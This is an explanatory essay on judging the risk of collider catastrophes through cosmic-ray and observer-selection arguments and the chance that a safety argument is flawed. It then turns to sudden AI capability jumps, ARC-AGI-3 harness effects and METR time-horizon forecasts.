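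Nobody had made protons collide at the LHC's energy before, but cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the earth since it formed. A cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. If *E* is its energy and *mc*² is the energy equivalent to a proton's mass, about 0.94 billion electronvolts, the energy available to make new particles is roughly

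$$\sqrt{2E\,mc^2}.$$

When a cosmic ray proton of 10¹⁷ electronvolts hits a stationary proton, the centre-of-mass energy is about 14 trillion electronvolts. The LHC's designers planned the same total, with 7 trillion from each beam.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) estimates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least this energy have hit the earth. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two largest detectors during the planned experiments. The Sun has about 10,000 times the earth's surface area, so cosmic rays have already caused as many collisions there as about a billion LHC programmes would, and the Sun still exists. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) uses slightly different assumptions and estimates 7.1 × 10²⁶ such collisions on the Sun in four billion years, about seven billion times as many as in ten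 years of the LHC.

The argument makes an unprecedented experiment look like one more repetition of a familiar event. After a billion safe collisions, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of about one in a billion that the next will cause a disaster. But the rule requires two assumptions that are open to doubt: that the collisions are alike in every way that matters, and that we would have known about any disaster.

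### Debris that stays behind

When a cosmic ray hits the earth, a dangerous particle produced by the collision might fly straight through. In a collider two beams meet head-on, so some of the debris is nearly at rest and could stay in the earth. The two kinds of collision may therefore not be equally dangerous, even if they release the same energy. In Balfour's terms, the speed of the debris is a circumstance we can't neglect.

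Dar, De Rújula and Heinz answered this objection for strangelets in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would destroy some of those stars, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how many there can be. Dar and his colleagues concluded that the probability of disaster was below two in a billion for each year RHIC ran.

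In 2008, Giddings and Mangano gave three arments about black holes, each meant to hold even if the ones before it failed. The first is that several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate immediately. The second applies if they don't evaporate. A charged black hole produced by a cosmic ray would slow down and stay in the earth, so the earth could have survived stable black holes until now only if they lost their charge quickly. Known physics suggests that a black hole that can't evaporate couldn't lose its charge quickly either.

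In case that was wrong too, Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. In some versions of the theory, it would take longer to consume the earth than the earth will otherwise last. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would quickly have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers see many such stars that have survived much longer than this would allow.

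This is a good reply, but it complicates the safety case. The simple version needs only a count of collisions, while the replies also need theories of magnetic fields, dense stars and gravity. Ord and colleagues count around thirty steps in the argument about strangelets.

### Only survivors can look back

The record of survival may also mislead us, because we would not be here to look back on it if something had destroyed the earth before we evolved. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, imagine that vacuum decay typically sterilises a region of space every 10,000 years. A few regions would escape by chance for billions of years, and every observer would live in one of them. They argue that our existence alone does not rule out this scenario.

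Someone might reply that we were more likely to exist if catastrophes are rare, so our existence is still evidence that they are rare. This reply depends on whether we may treat our existence as something we could have found to be otherwise. Tegmark and Bostrom avoid that dispute by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the earth's survival. Other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and we could have lived to see it if they had. Very old stars have survived too.

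Vacuum decay is the hardest case, because it travels as fast as light. We would never see it destroy a distant star, since it would reach us at the same moment as the news. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore use the earth's date of birth. Let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which habitable planets form at a time *t* after the Big Bang, and let τ be the average time between catastrophes at any one place. A place survives until *t* with probability *e*^(−*t*/τ), so the dates at which observers find that their planets formed follow the pattern

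$$f^*(t)\propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

The earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, a place would be about sixty times as likely to survive for 5 billion years as for 9.1 billion, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom calculate that if τ were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as the earth did. They conclude that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

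To apply this limit to colliders, they use an estimate from RHIC's safety report that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least a thousand times as often as the machine would. This gives a risk of at most

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^3}=10^{-12}\ \text{a year}.$$

Their method removes the bias in the simple argument, but the limit depends on a model of how planets form and on the assumption that our planet's date is typical for observers. The method also applies only to experiments whose equivalents occur in nature more often than we perform them, so cosmic rays provide no evidence about whether a new weapon or an engineered disease is safe.

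### When the safety argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this gap in its safety argument. Ord and colleagues conclude that we should allow for such mistakes before we accept a very small estimate of risk. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability *if their argument is sound*. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

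$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in ten thousand chance of disaster. The total is

$$(10^{-9}\times0.999)+(10^{-4}\times10^{-3})\approx1.01\times10^{-7},$$

or about one in ten million. This is a hundred times the report's figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. For an experiment that could kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 650.

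Even if the report had put the risk at 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the total would still be about one in ten million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. To be justified in believing a number that small, we would have to know that the laws behind it were theoretically universal in Clifford's sense and that nobody had made a mistake in applying them.

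Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: the theory (*T*) and the model (*M*) must be adequate, and the calculation (*C*) must be correct. If mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two,

$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C).$$

Lord Kelvin used an inadequate theory when he estimated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. The designers of Castle Bravo understood the theory but used an inadequate model. A calculation can also go wrong through a simple error, as in 1999, when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

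There is some evidence about how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but many flawed papers never get retracted. A long argument also gives its authors many chances to go wrong. If each of the thirty steps about strangelets had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be

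$$1-0.9999^{30}\approx0.003,$$

or about three in a thousand.

### The figure nobody can measure

The chance of disaster if the argument fails, *P*(*X* | not *A*), is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have "very little idea" what it should be for the LHC. Their own example uses one in a thousand instead of one in ten thousand, which makes the total about one in a million. The table varies only this figure and keeps the other two from the example above.

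| Risk if the argument fails | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Anyone who can choose the figure in the left column can get almost any answer they want. A critic may therefore say that the formula only makes a guess look like a measurement. The critic may add that a mistake in a safety argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the experts thought. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already extremely low, nearly every other value is higher, so allowing for mistakes usually raises it. They are right about the direction, but their reply doesn't establish the size of the increase.

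"Probing the Improbable" (2008) argues that anyone who assigns a very low probability to disaster in the event that a safety argument is flawed has to justify that figure. Suppose we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed. The chance of a disaster that kills everyone, given a flaw, would then have to be below about 0.15 per cent. The paper found no good argument for so low a value.

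But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make disaster likely, just as Mozley's doubts about induction gave no support to any particular miracle. Most of the ways an argument can fail leave the earth as safe as before. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for RHIC, and their corrected limit on the risk was still extremely low. To estimate the risk if an argument fails, we should ask what we would believe about the danger without it.

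Strangelets (clumps of strange matter) would be dangerous only if strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, colliders can produce negatively charged strangelets, and these react readily enough with ordinary matter to keep growing. Nobody has confirmed any of these conditions. Someone who gave each a 1 in 20 chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of disaster at 1 in 8,000. The three figures are still guesses, but anyone who proposes them has to defend each one, and a physicist who knows more about strange matter can correct them.

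This also helps with the worry that the formula could inflate any imagined danger. We can't prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman objected to an underwater bomb test partly because nobody has enough imagination to foresee what will happen far into new territory. That is true of every new experiment, so it gives no special reason to fear a bomb under water.

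The worry is harder to answer when someone does describe a mechanism, however far-fetched, and claims an enormous loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls this problem "Pascal's mugging": if tiny probabilities matter when the stakes are high enough, a person could apparently forbid almost anything by inventing a large enough disaster. The formula can't prevent this, because it accepts whatever numbers the person supplies. The person must still justify the probability, and imagining a bigger loss doesn't do that. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also points out that doing nothing is a choice too, so people who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed estimates from experts.

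Some tiny probabilities are trustworthy even though the argument for them might be wrong. Suppose a lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning, and there is a one in a thousand chance that someone has rigged the draw. Anyone who rigged it probably did so for his own ticket, so a stranger's ticket is no more likely to win than before. The stranger can accept the odds without being sure that the draw is fair. The safety of a collider is different, because a mistake in the argument for it might also hide a real danger.

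The worked example's result of one in ten million is therefore not a measured risk. The example shows that an argument with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed cannot justify a risk figure of one in a billion unless we have other grounds for thinking that disaster would be very unlikely even if the argument were flawed.

The best way to get such grounds is to find another argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If each of the three arguments about black holes had a one in a hundred chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But the same two physicists put all three together, and a single mistake about gravity could undermine more than one of them, much as one loose connector made all of OPERA's neutrinos seem early.

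## Language-model abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

A measurement fault caused OPERA's apparent break in the laws of physics. People who study AI have to consider the same possibility when a new system does something that earlier ones could not. A capability jump is a rise in AI systems' abilities, as measured by a test, that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts. It may come from a change in the system, or from a test that turns gradual improvement into an abrupt rise in the score.

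Most of the dispute is about language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that come next in the text. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts them. As developers use more computation for training, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers have followed over more than seven orders of magnitude. Many therefore hoped to predict what a larger model could do.

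### Arithmetic at 13 billion parameters

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected examples of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones do not. They called these abilities *emergent* and inferred that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while the computation used to train them grew by several orders of magnitude. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

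Flat results also misled experts on a test called Word in Context, in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault and proposed a different one. But Google later trained PaLM, a model of much the same design with 540 billion parameters, and it did better than chance.

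The model size at which an ability appears varies. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Researchers first found that one way of training models to follow instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but others soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

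Wei and colleagues were right that a flat curve of scores does not show where the scores will rise. The Indian prince could have watched water cool from forty degrees to twenty without learning what happens at zero. But an underlying quantity may be changing continuously while the scores stay flat.

### Ten steps in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the reported jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers scored addition digit by digit instead, larger models got steadily more digits right. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute at his university, that the mirage exists only because of the "choice of metric".

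Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a mistake in one step makes no other mistake more or less likely. The chance of completing the task is

$$P=p^{10}.$$

The model succeeds about 11 per cent of the time if *p* is 0.8, 35 per cent if it is 0.9, and 90 per cent if it is 0.99. A task of fifty steps needs a higher *p* for the same success rate.

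| Chance of getting each step right | Success on ten steps | Success on fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% |

Someone who looks only at the last column will see no change while the model goes from getting half the steps right to getting nine-tenths right. A short test makes progress even harder to see because it can't reliably detect low success rates. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of a hundred questions.

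The calculation also connects the score to the loss. If every token in the answer is equally hard, the loss per token is *L* = −ln *p*, and the chance of getting *n* tokens right is

$$P=p^n=e^{-nL}.$$

A smooth fall in *L* therefore produces a smooth rise in *P*, though one that starts so close to zero that nobody notices it.

Multiplying probabilities explains the long flat stretch better than it explains a sudden rise. To go from 10 per cent success to 90, a model has to cut its loss on the task about 22-fold, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. If ten times as much computation only halved the loss, the rise would take more than four tenfold increases in computation. When a score jumps between one model and the next size up, the loss on that task must also have fallen quickly, and multiplying probabilities does not explain that fall.

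Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism, warning that scoring only exact answers could disguise gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, they found that larger models assigned steadily higher probabilities to the right answers, even at sizes where scores stayed flat. But they noted that this did not explain the eventual rise in scores or show at what size to expect it.

### Half-right answers and real thresholds

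It makes sense to score only complete answers, because an accountant cannot use a sum with one wrong digit and a program with one fatal error does not run. A company that replaces its clerks once a system completes nine tasks in ten may do so suddenly, even if the system's steps improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a score can jump even when the model improves gradually, but the jump can still matter a great deal to people who rely on the answers.

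A smoother measure may also fail to predict the measure people care about. *Token edit distance* counts how many tokens would have to change to turn the model's answer into the right one. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to a test in which models unscramble the letters of a word. The distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off, and it was a poor guide to how many words the models got exactly right. Another partial measure was also a poor guide, since even a perfect forecast of it would have given an estimate of the exact score too noisy to be useful.

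Some jumps remain under a smoother measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two large collections of multiple-choice questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. A model scores a point when it gives the right option the highest probability, so a tiny change in its probabilities can turn a zero into a one. The experimenters therefore added two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the squared error of the model's probabilities. In copies of the models saved during training, all three measures stayed flat until the model's loss on general text fell below a certain level, and then all three improved.

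These results contradict the broadest version of the criticism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, makes that criticism when it states that the underlying measures follow a smooth and predictable curve. This is true of many tasks, but on MMLU and C-Eval the probability of the right answer also had a threshold. Some researchers have therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that, under this definition, an ability is emergent if models with a lower loss have it and models with a higher loss do not. The definition helps to compare models of different designs, but a forecaster would still need to know the critical loss.

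A threshold can also lie in what a network can compute. Most language models are *transformers*, networks that process text in successive layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that requires a minimum number of layers at each level of difficulty. A transformer one layer short of the minimum will fail under any method of scoring. The paper calls this a "very strong counterargument" to the claim that emergence is a mirage. The result refutes the claim that *every* jump comes from the scoring, but it does not show that missing layers caused the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected.

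Even a real jump in performance may involve no deep change inside a model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reserves the word "emergence" for cases in which a system reorganises itself so that a new and often simpler description fits it. A pocket calculator's perfect arithmetic is not emergent in this sense, because engineers built in each function. To find out whether a language model has reorganised itself, researchers have to examine its internal workings as well as its scores.

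### Predicting a threshold in advance

If the criticism is correct, researchers should be able to predict a jump by measuring the right quantity. They have tried this in several ways, with mixed results.

The most direct way to forecast a model's scores is to extrapolate from the amount of computation that went into it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that this often works under controlled conditions, where the models differ mainly in computation. It often fails in realistic conditions, because developers also change their data and methods and because the scores are noisy. Other forecasters first predict loss from computation, then scores from loss. The second step is less reliable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that small models all perform alike before a threshold and that different tasks follow curves of very different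 shapes, so reliable prediction "remains a challenge".

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compared three methods of predicting models' scores on 19 held-out subtasks. One used only a model's scale, and the other two used estimates of its underlying capabilities. On new data, the average squared error was 3.561 for scale alone, and 1.473 and 1.156 for the two capability methods. Estimates of a model's capabilities were therefore much more useful than its size for predicting scores. But the best method beat the second-best on only 12 of the 19 subtasks, and the methods predicted ordinary scores rather than when an ability would appear.

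*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) did predict that moment, in small transformers. Its method requires a *precursor*, an internal mechanism that researchers already know a model develops before it acquires the ability. They multiply the training step at which the precursor appears by about 1.19 to predict when the ability will appear. If the precursor appears at step 10,000, they expect the ability at about step 11,900. This gives a warning of roughly 15 per cent of the training time. The experimenters derived the factor from 80 training runs, then tested it on runs whose outcome they did not yet know.

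Each forecast was a range of times. In four sets of tests, the ability appeared within that range in 15 of 15 runs, 10 of 10, 9 of 10, and 5 of 5. The method also raised no false alarms in 33 cases built so that the ability would never appear. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of a false alarm in the next such case is still 1 in 35. A simpler version of the method failed in all ten cases where the precursor was useful for the task by itself. The loss curve indicated which runs would acquire the ability earlier, but gave no advance warning.

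This is good evidence that some sudden abilities are predictable, though for a different reason from the one Schaeffer and colleagues gave. The forecasters looked inside the network, as an observer of Babbage's engine would have to look inside the case, rather than finding a smoother way to score the ability. They could do so because they knew which ability to expect and which mechanism comes before it. Nobody has shown that the method works on the largest models, and it cannot be used to predict an ability that nobody has thought of.

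### From 0.37 per cent to 62.7 in six months

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of abstract reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and people who had never seen the games solved all of them. The best AI score at launch was 0.37 per cent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On 3 September, ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7 per cent.

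The scoring formula exaggerates improvement. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the test, scores each level by how few actions a player takes compared with a human. As The Decoder explains, the score is the *square* of the human's number of actions divided by the AI's:

$$\text{level score}=\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1 per cent, and one that takes twice as many scores 25 per cent. The first model would raise its score 25-fold by becoming five times as efficient.

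But squaring cannot explain the whole rise. ARC Prize planned to stop an AI at five times the human count. If it did so on every level, each completed level earned at least 4 per cent, so a total of 0.37 per cent means the model failed to finish most of them. Without squaring, the model's total would have been at most 1.85 per cent, and Astra's would have been around 60 per cent or higher.

The score rose in several steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent on 9 July, and Anthropic's Opus 5 30.2 per cent on 24 July. Dividing each score by 100 minus that score gives a ratio that grew roughly four to six times at each step from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Astra, so the climb looks fairly even on that scale. But anyone can find a suitable scale after the event, as with the formulas that would fit any number on Babbage's wheel. In May, the two latest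 models had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, and nobody could have predicted the rise from those figures.

By July there was a trend to extrapolate. The newsletter writer Alberto said in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if one extended the line "the way the AI guys like to do", models would master the test by the end of the year. Whether he was right depends on which scores we count.

### Two scores on the same day

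Astra scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same day. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes each state of the game to the model and controls what earlier information the model can use. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

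OpenAI had already turned on the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol, as it reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent without any change to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Systems compared | Scores | What changed |
|---|---|---|
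| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Astra, both Standard | 0.37% and 62.7% | the model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, both Standard | 7.8% and 62.7% | the model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard and OpenAI's settings | 7.8% and 38.3% | the harness |
| Astra, Standard and Provider Adapter | 62.7% and 99.9% | the harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Standard, Astra Provider Adapter | 7.8% and 99.9% | both |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison in the last row circulated most widely, but that comparison combines a change of model with a change of harness. The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent is the fair measure of progress between the two models. The harness made more difference than how long Astra reasoned. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

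However, a harness that preserves reasoning changes what the whole system can do, and any developer can use the same features, so the 99.9 per cent is not a measurement error like the one caused by OPERA's loose connector. François Chollet, who devised the test, considers such general settings fair if nobody designed them for ARC-AGI-3 and companies report them clearly. The Standard score is better for comparing models, while the adapter score is closer to what a customer could get from the complete system.

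Later results show the same gap. In ARC Prize's table, updated to 20 November 2026, GPT-6.2 scores 100 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72. The table's single ARC-AGI-3 column mixes harnesses, giving the Standard score for Opus 5 but the adapter score for Astra, so a plot of the column shows a larger leap than the models made. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from a small outlet, gives Standard scores of 81.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 70.3 for GPT-6.2. If these are correct, Alberto's extrapolation came true for complete systems but not yet for models in the Standard harness. Some other new models have hardly improved, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42 per cent in October.

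A higher score on the games may also overstate the gain in general reasoning. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. A broad improvement in reasoning should have helped with those games too, though these results don't prove that Anthropic trained for the test.

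### Loss, steps and whole tasks

The evidence for continuity is strongest for the loss on general text, but that loss is an average over all the tokens in the text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of about 2.3 on that token. If the model suddenly learned to add perfectly, its average loss would fall by only 0.000023, too little to notice on the curve. Many abilities could therefore appear abruptly at different times while the average loss fell smoothly. Inferring from a smooth loss that each ability improves smoothly is a mistake like that of the geologists who took constant laws to imply constant rates.

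The evidence is mixed on whether accuracy on single steps improves gradually. It does for addition problems, but on MMLU and C-Eval the probability of the right answer stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a threshold. Researchers therefore have to measure single-step accuracy for each kind of task.

Even a smooth rise in accuracy on single steps does not imply a smooth rise in success on whole tasks. The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that it will complete 35 per cent of tasks. With the same accuracy, it would complete 90 per cent if one misunderstanding caused all the mistakes in a task, so that the steps succeeded or failed together, and about 60 per cent if it corrected half of its independent mistakes.

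A model may also get the steps right but fail to combine them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes Claude Opus 4.7 playing cd82, an ARC-AGI-3 game where the player reproduces a picture by turning a container and pouring paint. By its fourth move the model had recorded that one action turns the container, and by its sixth that another pours the paint, but it never combined the two to make the picture. As of July, no leading model had got past the game's first level in the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI's harness preserved its reasoning between moves.

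## Forecasting AI progress when the trend may break

Many forecasters draw a line through AI's past results and extend it, assuming that systems will keep improving at about the same rate. This is moderate uniformity applied to a rate, and geologists learned from Bretz's flood that rates can change while the laws of nature stay the same. A trend can break when one system scores far above the line, which is a discontinuity, or when the line becomes steeper or flatter and stays that way.

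### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people who attempt it. A system's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can work alone for two hours. When systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

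METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the system's horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. If β is 1, for example, it is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon.

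In January 2026 METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. With a doubling time of *d* days, the horizon after *t* days should be 320 × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes.

| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast for November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
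| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

The projected task length for November 2027 ranges from less than two working weeks at the slowest rate to nearly ten months at the fastest. Saying only that the trend will continue is not yet a forecast, because the same record fits several rules, as it did with Babbage's engine.

The most recent period better reflects how developers train models now, because training methods have changed since 2019. But it contains fewer models, and anyone who picks the starting date after noticing that progress sped up will tend to exaggerate the change.

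The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the new estimate also covered fewer models. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent.

The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

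This could explain part of the acceleration, because models crossed the easy stretch in 2024. In METR's figures, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 days. After the easy stretch, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 113 days, which is slower but still much faster than the long-run rate. Each estimate rests on only two models, so the comparison suggests that the acceleration is partly real but doesn't show how large it is.

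Errors in the human task times affect the time horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that raises every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so a forecast date would be wrong by about 106 days at the fastest growth rate and 236 at the slowest. The slope could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks.

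### Horizons above 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a system's success rate falls to one half, and for that it needs enough tasks that the system fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those. If a system completes nearly all the long tasks, the fitted curve reaches one half at a task length beyond the data, much as Clifford's large triangle lay beyond the surveyors' measurements.

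The three forecasts differ most in November 2026, but by then all of them are above 16 hours, which is too high for METR's tasks to show which was right.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecaster can therefore have good evidence that the trend continues for tasks a computer can mark, but know little about whether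 it continues for other tasks.

### Other measures of progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so on this measure the trend broke once and has been steady since.

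The technology writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Fourteen or fifteen points a year would then mean nearly three doublings, or one about every four months. This fits METR's results well, but it is weak confirmation, because the conversion is based on the same models' time horizons.

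The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the method to tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer security. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept the figure between 4.1 and 5.0. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it is unclear whether these results are an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

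AISI was right to be cautious, because its tasks had also become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The results show that both models were better than expected, but not by how much, so nobody could work out a new doubling time from them.

A series can also stay flat while systems improve. In late 2026 OpenAI published figures for the *perplexity* of its models, which rises and falls with the loss. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar perplexity, while GPT-6.2 was far ahead of both. Yet METR's horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. During those years OpenAI made most of its progress in the later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure. Anyone who relied on perplexity alone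 would have missed that progress and then seen the trend break at GPT-6.2.

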